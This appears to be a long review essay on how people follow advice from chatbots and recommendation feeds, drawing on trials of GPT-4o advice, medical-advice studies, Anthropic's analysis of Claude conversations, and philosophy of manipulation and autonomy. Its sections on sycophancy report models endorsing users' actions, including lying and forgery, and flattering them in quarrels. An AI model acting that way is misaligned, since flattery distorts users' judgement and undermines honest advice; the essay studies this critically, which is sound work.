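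Luettgau and colleagues say they saw no sign of algorithm aversion, in contrast to earlier research. But nobody in the trial received advice from a human, so the trial can't show whether people would have followed advice from a friend or a careers counsellor more often.

### Taking advice from a coin

An older experiment suggests that people will act on advice that has little authority. In 2013, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could let a virtual coin settle it. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job and 1,686 about whether to break up with a partner.

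Two months later, 63% of survey respondents had made the choice that matched their coin toss. About 50% would have matched it by luck if everyone had ignored the coin. About half of the people whose coin came up for a change had made it, compared with a quarter of those whose coin came up against it, so the toss raised the chance of a change by about 25 percentage points. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or having a child, it raised the chance by 11 points, and 56% of people's choices matched the coin.

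Levitt considers these effects an upper limit, because many people didn't answer the surveys and some may not have answered truthfully. Everyone had also come to the site willing to toss a coin, unlike most people facing a divorce. Still, the result of a coin toss isn't based on anything about a person's life and comes with no reasons. If it can influence even a few major decisions, the fact that people often follow a chatbot's advice is weak evidence that they judged the advice to be good.

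The 63% and the 75.6% are not directly comparable. On a yes-or-no question, half of people will match a coin flip by chance, but an open-ended suggestion has no such baseline.

Levitt suggests that some people want to give up control because they expect to regret a choice less if it wasn't really theirs. That could also be part of a chatbot's appeal. He also found that people whose coin landed on making an important change were happier six months later than those whose coin landed on not making one. Some of them had probably been too cautious and needed only a push. So people could benefit from following a chatbot's advice even if the advice wasn't especially wise.

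### Serious problems and high stakes

In the British trial, people were most likely to follow advice about problems of intermediate severity. They were least likely to follow it if they rated their problem as very severe, but 62% of that group still said they had followed it.

The researchers also had a language model judge the stakes of the main advice in each conversation by how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because it suggests that users don't become more cautious when more could go wrong.

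The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Someone with a very severe problem may have been advised to see a doctor, which would be sensible to do. People should be more cautious about high-stakes advice if it is more likely to be wrong or if a mistake would do more harm, but they can be cautious and still follow the advice by checking it first. The trial didn't measure whether participants checked the advice, and most of them brought fairly low-stakes problems.

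More importantly, participants saw almost no bad advice. The researchers had trained a smaller language model to detect harmful replies, using examples that doctors, counsellors and occupational coaches had rated. Whenever it flagged a reply, GPT-4o wrote a new one. When the team later reviewed the flagged replies, they judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. (The experts often disagreed with one another about what counted as harmful, so these figures are approximate.)

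The low rate is reassuring about ordinary questions. But the trial couldn't test whether people would reject bad advice, which appropriate reliance also requires.

### Whether the advice made anyone feel better

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and similar subjects into one measure of well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was no longer detectable. Access to personal details improved well-being slightly at the follow-up, but only to about the level of the control group.

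People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who said they hadn't, but the same was true for advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later, whatever the advice is.

The control group also had a pleasant conversation with GPT-4o, so the trial doesn't show how chatbot advice compares with no conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better just after talking to a chatbot than just after writing in a journal, particularly when the subject was negative. It didn't establish whether the benefit lasts. In the British trial, well-being had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up.

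General well-being may also be the wrong measure of much of this advice. Someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview can get excellent help without being measurably happier two weeks later.

The trial also found no sign that the advice caused serious harm. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. The trial did not focus on people in crisis, who might respond very differently.

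### Good medical knowledge and poor decisions

A chatbot's advice can be sound in general and still lead someone to a bad decision. An Oxford team tested this with 1,298 people chosen to resemble the British adult population (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is exhausted and constantly out of breath. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned some to use a language model and others ordinary methods, such as a web search or their own judgement.

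People with a language model made no better decisions than people without one, even though the models did well on standard tests of medical knowledge. The researchers attributed this to the conversations between users and the models. Users often didn't know which details to mention, and small changes in how they worded a question could produce very different answers. The replies also mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart.

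These problems compound, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of mentioning the details that matter, the model has a 95% chance of giving the right answer once it has them, and the user has a 70% chance of picking that answer out of the reply. The chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 40%. A model that always answered correctly once it had the details would raise that only to 42%, while a model that always got the missing details by asking would raise it to about 67%.

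A medical exam question already contains the relevant facts, so a model's exam score doesn't measure most of this difficulty. The Oxford trial was also partly artificial, because the participants weren't ill. A real patient could notice new symptoms and answer questions about them that a written scenario doesn't cover, but might also be frightened and explain things badly.

In the British government's trial, most people who discussed their health said they acted on GPT-4o's recommendations. But the Oxford results suggest that people can draw the wrong conclusions from such a conversation even when the model is capable of answering correctly.

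### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel gives only one side of the story, and the chatbot may accept it. This is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone who asked whether they had been wrong to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on the discussion site Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

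That case comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though this figure combines rather different tests.

Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of 3,027 general requests for advice. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning 48 percentage points. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the community had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. When given 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

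These percentages leave out replies that took no explicit position. The typical model took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. If it endorsed 47% of those 1,432, it explicitly approved of about one harmful action in ten overall, which is far less than half but still a lot of approval for lying and forgery.

The researchers give more detail in a preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the rates may not apply to newer models. The models still endorsed people's actions much more often than humans did when the researchers counted the neutral replies in other ways.

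The human answers in the preprint came from professional advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit. These people were strangers to the person asking and had no reason to spare anyone's feelings. A close friend might take that person's side as readily as a chatbot does.

For the Reddit posts about who was at fault, the models had to answer with only a verdict. They sided with 51% of the writers, about what random guessing would produce. Because the sample included no posts whose writers the community had cleared, that figure alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering people or were bad at judging quarrels.

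### What a flattering reply does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

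Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table gives the average difference between those who received approval and those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
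| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had opinions about what had happened. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This difference may be partly because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

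Participants rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement, so a label saying "written by AI" is unlikely to protect people from this kind of influence.

The main weakness of the experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. The researchers compared approval with criticism, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much came from criticism making them apologetic. They tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

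In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault. The critical chatbot condemned everyone's behaviour, but some people may have done nothing wrong, and an apology from them would not be an improvement. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgement because independent readers had judged each one. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how many people in the live conversations later apologised.

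In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relationship between how sycophantic a conversation was overall and whether the person later followed the advice. But flattery and replies designed to win the user's approval, analysed separately, were each associated with higher rates of following it. They hadn't planned that analysis, and people who want to act on something may also invite flattery.

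A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings may make this problem worse, much as a feed that maximises engagement does. A person who is told they were right in an argument with their partner will probably rate the reply highly, while the partner, who is still waiting for an apology, doesn't get to rate it.

### After five days of advice

Researchers can learn little from one conversation about trust that builds up over months. The nearest evidence comes from *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study in which Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot kept no information between conversations, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

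People became more willing to take the chatbot's advice as the days passed, whichever version they had. The rise was modest, about a third of the ordinary day-to-day variation in one person's answers. They also felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent.

Personalisation had a different effect than in the British trial. After the first day, people using either personalised version were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people using the ordinary one, though those using the questionnaire-based version later largely caught up. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon, but this can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. They acknowledge that that version's instructions on how to personalise may have been responsible.

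Participants also became less comfortable asking other people for advice if their chatbot had no personal information or remembered earlier conversations, but not if they had the questionnaire-based version. By the end, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert. If months of use had the same effect, chatbots could gradually replace the people who might correct their advice. But the study lasted only five days, and because every participant talked to a chatbot, it can't rule out that thinking about difficult relationships was enough to make people less comfortable asking others.

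### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how people behave outside experiments by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages without permission.

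The researchers looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't reflect their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued or did next. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that they are under surveillance, calling a partner "toxic" after hearing one side, or writing every message for a user to copy when courting someone.

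Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Milder cases were much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. Software accounted for about 40% of all use, which kept the overall average low.

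The 8% is consistent with the low rate of harmful replies in the British trial. Experts in that trial defined harm as a departure from good professional practice, while Sharma and colleagues also count conversations in which the user hands over a decision, even if Claude's answer is reasonable.

The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had been realized. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users still held the belief. In 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, users had acted in ways that didn't seem to reflect their own values. Many of them had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then returned to say that they regretted it or that it hadn't sounded like them.

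Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a probable minimum, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the classifier's mistakes could also make the rates too high. If it wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe distortions of reality, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the conversations it marked that way. In tests, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which doesn't rule out such errors. When looking for users who treated Claude as their master, it also wrongly included users who had told Claude to call them master.

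The figures are for conversations, not people, so they don't show whether many users defer occasionally or a few defer constantly. The researchers describe some users who asked Claude what to do before almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. Both the potential for harm and evidence of actual harm were more common in conversations with signs of dependence, emotional attachment or personal crisis. These are correlations, and people in a crisis may make decisions they regret with or without a chatbot.

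In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect changes in the models, in how much people trust them or in who leaves ratings. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. They may have good reasons for wanting someone else to decide, but they rated the conversations before they could know how the decision would turn out.

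## When steering or deference undermines autonomy

Some people who sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude said afterwards that it hadn't sounded like them. Their complaint was about autonomy, which means governing one's own life by reasons and desires one would endorse on reflection. This is separate from whether the message worked, since people can get a good result despite losing some autonomy and can make terrible mistakes with their autonomy intact.

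### Hidden influence

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, discusses the work of the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 2019 defined manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, which usually works by exploiting a weakness. A manager who wants her staff to work late can persuade them with overtime pay or coerce them by threatening their jobs. Either way, they know what she is doing and make up their own minds, even if the threat leaves them only one acceptable option. Manipulation works only if its target doesn't notice or understand it.

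In one of their examples, you love martinis but know you shouldn't drink. If your friends parade martinis in front of you, they are tempting you but not manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing. Now suppose other friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, without telling you why. They have manipulated you, even though you end up doing what you thought best. On this view, manipulation violates a person's autonomy, whether or not it harms their interests.

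Nobody can know every cause of their own decisions, so on this view, influence is manipulative only if someone means to hide it. A smoker can be unaware of the psychology behind a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet without being manipulated, because she can guess who put it there and why. But she would have reason to feel manipulated if she learned that the alcohol industry had paid for it.

OkCupid's false match scores are a clear case of manipulation, because members took them for the site's honest estimates. A video feed is harder to classify. Most viewers know that the platform wants them to keep watching, and a next video that starts by itself tempts them openly. But viewers don't know what the software has inferred about them. Brown cites a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people felt stressed, defeated or useless. An advert timed for such a moment would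 be manipulative, because a teenager wouldn't know why it had appeared then. Facebook denied targeting people in this way.

Software that learns by itself is a problem for this definition. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a ranker learned to make partisan users more extreme without anyone planning it. Since nobody meant to hide anything, this wouldn't count as manipulation, although the users would be no better off than if somebody had meant to. A company that discovered the pattern and kept the ranker could fairly be said to have intended the result. But a company that never checked would not count as manipulating anyone, which gives companies a reason not to check. One alternative is to define manipulation as careless influence, which would cover that company too.

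The same difficulty arises when a chatbot's flattery leads someone to leave a job, if its makers only wanted users to like its replies. If an employer had secretly paid for the chatbot to recommend its vacancies, the recommendation would be manipulation even if the new job suited the person perfectly.

### Wanting to want something

A viewer may know what a feed is doing and still be unable to stop watching. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of free will fits this case better. Sider defines its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

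Frankfurt argues that people have free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the desire to stop had moved them instead. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has no such second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire moves them.

Brown applies this to recommenders. If someone stops at a video for twelve seconds, the platform records the same thing whether they enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time or have looked away to talk to their spouse. A ranker that learns only from such records in effect treats every viewer as a wanton.

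Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design. The example supports only the weaker conclusion that a ranker with no information about what people want to want will sometimes serve those desires and sometimes frustrate them. The evidence on how often it frustrates them is mixed. The experiment with screen-time limits suggested that people would endorse most of their social media use, but far from all of it.

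The distinction is also useful for dating and advice. A man may be drawn to people who treat him badly and wish he weren't, while an app that learns from his likes keeps showing him more of them. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and, on reflection, wants to be a painter. If she asks a chatbot about her next job and mentions only her salary and mortgage, she may get excellent advice on satisfying a desire she doesn't endorse. The chatbot could ask what she wants from her work, whereas most feeds never ask users what they want.

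Frankfurt's test also has a weakness, because outside influences can shape second-order desires too. Suppose a feed gradually turns a man into a devoted follower of a political activist, and he is glad of the change. His first- and second-order desires now agree, so he passes the test regardless of how he acquired them. The test could also require that nobody manipulated him into the desires he endorses, but we would then still have to decide what counts as manipulation.

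### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people find out what they want. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms settle such questions. His example is a wristband that infers emotions from tone of voice. In his view, someone who says they are angry because the wristband detected anger has given up the job of making up their own mind.

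Brown replies that House didn't defer to the software. The suggestions prompted her to ask a question, which she answered for herself. That seems right, and it explains why the same recommendation can support one person's autonomy and weaken another's.

Even a good question can rest on a mistaken assumption. Brown imagines Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she sees less of her conservative relatives. But the software may have chosen the posts because of the part of London she lives in, in which case she may not have the trait she changed her life to escape.

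### The defence of nudging

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend steering. A canteen has to put some food at eye level, where customers are more likely to take it. Putting the healthy food there nudges people towards a better lunch but leaves them free to choose anything else. Thaler and Sunstein argue that since no arrangement is neutral, the canteen might as well pick a helpful one.

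Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), extends this defence to recommendation software. People's preferences have always come partly from their culture, and for centuries the Church severely restricted the choices of ordinary Europeans. Danaher tests AI assistants against the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy: a person needs reasons they can understand, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

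Recommendations may help with the second condition, because a very long list of options can be as useless as a very short one. *Dating Through the Filters* (Nader, 2021) cites an experiment in which 3% of customers bought jam from a stand with 24 varieties, while 30% bought from a stand with six. Danaher notes that the wider evidence on having too many options is mixed.

The fact that something has to come first in a feed doesn't mean that every order respects the viewer equally. A canteen has to put something at eye level too, but that doesn't justify choosing whatever earns it the most money. Thaler and Sunstein's defence also relies on people being able to choose something else. Canteen customers can all see the same whole counter, so they can notice where the salad is and complain about it together. A viewer sees only her own feed, which changes as she uses it, and has no easy way to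 compare it with what the software left out or showed other people.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this kind of constantly updated, personal steering "hypernudging". Danaher answers that it differs from ordinary nudging only in degree, and that personalisation often serves preferences the user has already expressed. The difference in degree still matters, because people can search a video service only for titles they know exist. On a dating app, users can't choose someone whose profile they never see, so the app removes options as well as rearranging them.

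A chatbot's steering is easier to resist in one respect, because the user can ask for alternatives or for the case against its advice. But the user has to think to ask, and the same chatbot writes the answer.

### Whom people come to want

Nader argues that dating apps can influence desire itself. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of similar people. If most shoppers who buy chips also buy salsa, the software will suggest salsa to anyone with chips in their basket, without any information about what either product is. In the same way, an app can sort people by race without recording it, because people's likes often follow racial lines. In OkCupid's data, for example, members generally preferred people of their own race, and men other than black men rated black women lower than other women.

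Users then see mostly people whom similar users have liked, which can start a feedback loop. Nader adds that people respond to being told someone is a good match, as OkCupid found. An app could therefore make its users' choices more alike and deepen their racial preferences.

Recommendation algorithms can override what people say they want. Some users of the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel who had stated no ethnic preference reported seeing only people of their own ethnicity. The company said that, according to its data, people who state no preference still tend to prefer their own group.

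Nader considers the objection that people can't be morally criticized for their desires, such as a preference for dark hair, and that an app that predicts those desires correctly is working as intended. Drawing on other philosophers, Nader replies that racial preferences are different. Excluding a whole race assumes that its members all look alike, and it continues a history of exclusion that includes bans on interracial marriage. But Nader admits that an app designed to resist such preferences would serve some users' wishes and not others'.

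Frankfurt's distinction resolves part of this dilemma. A woman who selects "no preference" may know that she usually likes people of her own ethnicity and want to be more open. If so, the app has treated her second-order desire as a mistaken report of her first-order ones. It could respect her autonomy by following her stated choice, whatever one thinks of racial preferences in general. Respect for autonomy is a much less useful guide when a user states a racial preference and stands by it.

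The more damaging objection is that Nader infers the effect of apps on desire from shopping sites, video recommendations and a simulation, though the evidence that apps affect whom people meet and message is good. In the experiments with slanted video recommendations, people's viewing changed much more than their attitudes. Somebody whose app shows only one kind of person may still be just as attracted to other kinds of people they meet at a party.

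That would make the app less powerful than Nader fears, though it would still narrow people's choices without notifying them. Nader favours mixing some random profiles into the recommendations. A company that did this for only some users could also find out whether the two groups' tastes diverge.

### The Whispering Earring

Hidden motives, unwanted desires and narrowed options are all faults in the steering. Scott Alexander imagines advice without these faults in the story now known as "The Whispering Earring", from his 2012 blog post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*.

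A magical earring whispers advice to whoever wears it. Its first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off", which it never repeats if the wearer ignores it. After that, its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, though not always the best possible. It aims only at the wearer's happiness. At first it advises on major decisions, then on bedtime and breakfast, and eventually on each muscle movement, until the wearer obeys by reflex.

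The records describe 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the earring's advice. Most ended up rich and much loved, with large families. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the parts of the brain used for thinking had wasted away. A sage puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it away for good.

Alexander leaves the argument implicit. It can be set out like this:

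1. In each decision, the wearer does better by following the earring than by deciding for herself.
2. She therefore has a good reason to follow it each time.
3. If she follows it every time, she stops making decisions and eventually can't make them.
4. Making her own decisions has a value apart from the results.
5. A series of reasonable choices can therefore cost her something that good results don't replace.

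The fourth premise is the most contested. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon supports it with an example. He wants to choose the furniture and pictures for his own apartment, even if a decorator would do it better, because he wants them to reflect his own taste. He feels more strongly about choosing his own career and how to live.

One of the first readers to comment on the story rejected the premise, asking why it matters who lives such a successful life, as long as someone does. Alexander replied by asking whether she would swallow a worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and lived a better version of her life. His reply changes the subject from autonomy to survival. If wearing the earring in effect kills the wearer, she has an obvious reason to refuse it that has nothing to do with the value of making decisions.

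*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, an essay from 2026, disputes this point about survival. It argues that if the earring preserves a person's memories, goals and affections, the person may have moved to better hardware rather than died. Even if so, that doesn't answer the argument about autonomy. One reader of the essay pointed out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would win more games if he copied a computer's moves, but he would be playing less chess.

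Another reader of the original story thought the earring was too easy to refuse because it wastes away the wearer's brain, and proposed a pair of glasses instead. Through them, honest people look trustworthy, suitable partners look more beautiful and salad tastes amazing. A dial sets the strength of the effect. The wearer still makes every choice, and it is much harder to say what they have lost than with the earring. A good recommender is more like the glasses than the earring, because it makes some options more attractive and leaves the person to pick one.

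The earring could also harm people in a less mysterious way, by preventing them from learning. Suppose a woman's own decisions are worth 5 units in the first year and improve by 1 a year with practice. The earring's advice is always worth 1 more than her own decision would be. If she follows it from the start, she never practises, so her own decisions stay at 5 and she gets 6 every year, or 24 over four years. Without it she would get 5, 6, 7 and 8, or 26. Once she has stopped practising, the earring is right each time it says she would do worse on her own, but it was also right to tell her to take it off.

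### Doctors, maps and the power to stop

People already follow doctors' advice and map directions without checking the reasoning behind them, and few consider themselves less free for it. *Contra the usual interpretation* compares the earring to stimulants for attention deficit disorder, which help the essay's author do what they already wanted to do. It also notes that nobody consciously controls each muscle when they speak.

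These examples show that people can rely on help for some things without losing their autonomy, but not that they can rely on it for everything. A driver with a map still chooses where to go, and a patient can get a second opinion or decide that a treatment isn't worth its side effects. The earring chooses the destination too. A chatbot that answers one question about a contract is like the map, but it becomes more like the earring if the same person also asks it whom to marry, what to say and when to shower.

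Delegation can also be an exercise of autonomy. Danaher points out that someone who doesn't understand a recommendation may still understand why they chose to rely on its source. A person who lets software choose their films so they can spend more time watching has made a sensible decision about what deserves their attention. The 2026 essay treats the earring's opening warning as a rough form of such consent. But the wearer hears the warning only once, before she knows what wearing the earring is like, and her decision covers the rest of her life. Most people would want to renew such consent from time to time.

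The power to stop may therefore matter most. Danaher stresses that people can refuse an assistant's influence, and that each person is the best judge of whether a choice has made them happy. This advice is useful to someone whose feed leaves them miserable, but it wouldn't help anyone wearing the earring, because all the wearers are happy. To protect their autonomy, people need some reason to stop other than dissatisfaction, and the ability to manage afterwards.

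A reader of the original story suggested wearing the earring for a day or two a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever gave him advice for which he couldn't see a plausible reason. He would lose some of the benefit, but he would keep making his own decisions and judging the advice.

### Results and the doing

To help people decide which tasks to hand over, Danaher separates those that are valuable mainly for their results, such as splitting a restaurant bill, from those that are valuable in themselves, such as reading philosophy if they enjoy it. He finds budgeting boring and does it badly, so he was glad when his bank's software took over, and he now saves more money. He has probably become worse at tracking his spending without it, but he doesn't think that matters.

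Relying on software for help can leave people less skilled. Danaher describes an experiment in which people solved a logic puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Those whose software showed them which moves were allowed solved it faster at first. In the long run, those who had worked without prompts solved it more efficiently, and eight months later they remembered better how to solve it. Danaher recommends avoiding help when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of skill is likely to spread to other tasks, and the practical benefit is slight. He also notes that help with routine tasks could free up attention for people short of money or time, who may need it most.

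On this view, people lose little when a recommender finds them a film, unless they enjoy browsing. Finding a date also matters mostly for the result, but getting to know the person matters largely for its own sake. Danaher discusses apps that send affectionate messages to a partner on a schedule. The philosopher Evan Selinger objects that affectionate messages matter because the sender is thinking of the partner at that moment. Nothing is lost if software sends a text saying that someone has arrived safely, but an automated "I miss you" may lose most of its point.

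Danaher replies that people also say "I love you too" without thinking. That shows that habit, like an app, can make a message meaningless, but it isn't a reason to use the app. A chatbot that helps a shy person find words for what they feel is different, because the thought is still theirs.

Career decisions can matter both for their results and for the thinking that goes into them. Someone who wants a job with shorter hours can leave the search to software. But if they are trying to work out what they want from their life, they find out partly by thinking it through themselves.

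### Choices that change the chooser

Even excellent evidence may not settle some decisions. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice transformative if it leads to an experience that people can't properly imagine beforehand and that may change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman who has never been a parent doesn't know what parenthood would be like for her, and becoming a parent may change the standards by which she judges her life.

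Suppose a chatbot tells her that among people very like her, 80% of those who had a child were glad they did, and 70% of those who didn't were glad they hadn't. Each group was judging by the values it ended up with. The parents may have come to love a life they would once have disliked, and the others may have grown equally attached to theirs. She can use the figures to estimate how satisfied she is likely to be afterwards, but not to decide whether to become the person who would feel that way. Similarly, a measure of engagement doesn't settle whether a feed should change someone's tastes.

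Better data wouldn't remove this problem. Levitt's coin tosses were random, so they avoid confusing the effects of a change with existing differences between people who make it and people who don't. But participants reported their happiness six months later, after the change had time to affect them.

Brown sides with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that it is rational to base such decisions on the experience of similar people. A woman deciding whether to have a child would want to know if most people in her position had been miserable as parents. But the figures shouldn't settle the decision. If she had never wanted a child and had one only because 80 is more than 70, she would be putting strangers' satisfaction ahead of her own desires. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like, and a chatbot can raise that question but can't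 answer it for anyone.

Few choices on a feed or a dating app are transformative in this sense. A video lasts minutes, and a couple who meet through an app usually have months to get to know each other before they commit. Many people can try a new line of work or go back to their old one. A chatbot's advice needs the most caution when someone can neither try the new life first nor return to the old one.

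### Where the views agree and where they part

None of these views gives a reason to object to steering if the person knows roughly who is steering them and why, endorses the desire it serves, can find and take other options, and could still decide without help. They all imply that OkCupid was wrong to give its members false scores, because the site hid what it was doing, members wanted true information about whom to date, and the false scores made it harder for them to compare their options.

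These accounts disagree when only some of the conditions hold. Suppose a viewer knows that a feed is built to keep her watching, and she stays up until three watching it, wishing she could stop. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum wouldn't call this manipulation, because nobody has hidden anything from her. Frankfurt would say she isn't free, because she is acting on a desire she doesn't want to act on.

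The verdicts are reversed when a man tells a dating app that he wants to be more open about whom he dates, and the app quietly moves people he would normally overlook to the top of his list. This helps him become who he wants to be, but through hidden influence. The app could satisfy both views by telling him what it is doing.

A woman might follow a chatbot's excellent advice about everything, understand what she is doing and be glad of it. Openness wouldn't settle her case. Nobody has manipulated her, and her desires agree at both levels. Only someone who accepts the earring argument's fourth premise, that making one's own decisions has value apart from the results, will think she has lost anything. Many people would accept that premise for a decision as important as marriage but not for one as minor as what to eat for breakfast.

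## Ways to change the feed: other rankings, user controls and law

A company can rank posts by something other than predicted engagement, users can take over some of the ranking, and governments can force companies to change their feeds. Researchers have tested the first two in randomised experiments, but most of the legal cases are unfinished. Any of the three can fail despite good intentions. For example, when a Chinese platform sent viewers messages telling them to go to bed, the messages made them stay up later.

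### Five other rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on people's own Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election and included 9,386 people, who installed a browser extension. Whenever they opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared but left advertisements in place. A control group kept each platform's usual ranking.

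The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and took the other three from a competition. The table gives each ranking's effect on affective polarisation. To measure this, the researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards each party's supporters and how comfortable they were having those supporters as friends.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
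|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took an unexpected side | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
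| Add News | Added news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other side shrank by about 1.5 degrees. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which not everyone would count as progress.

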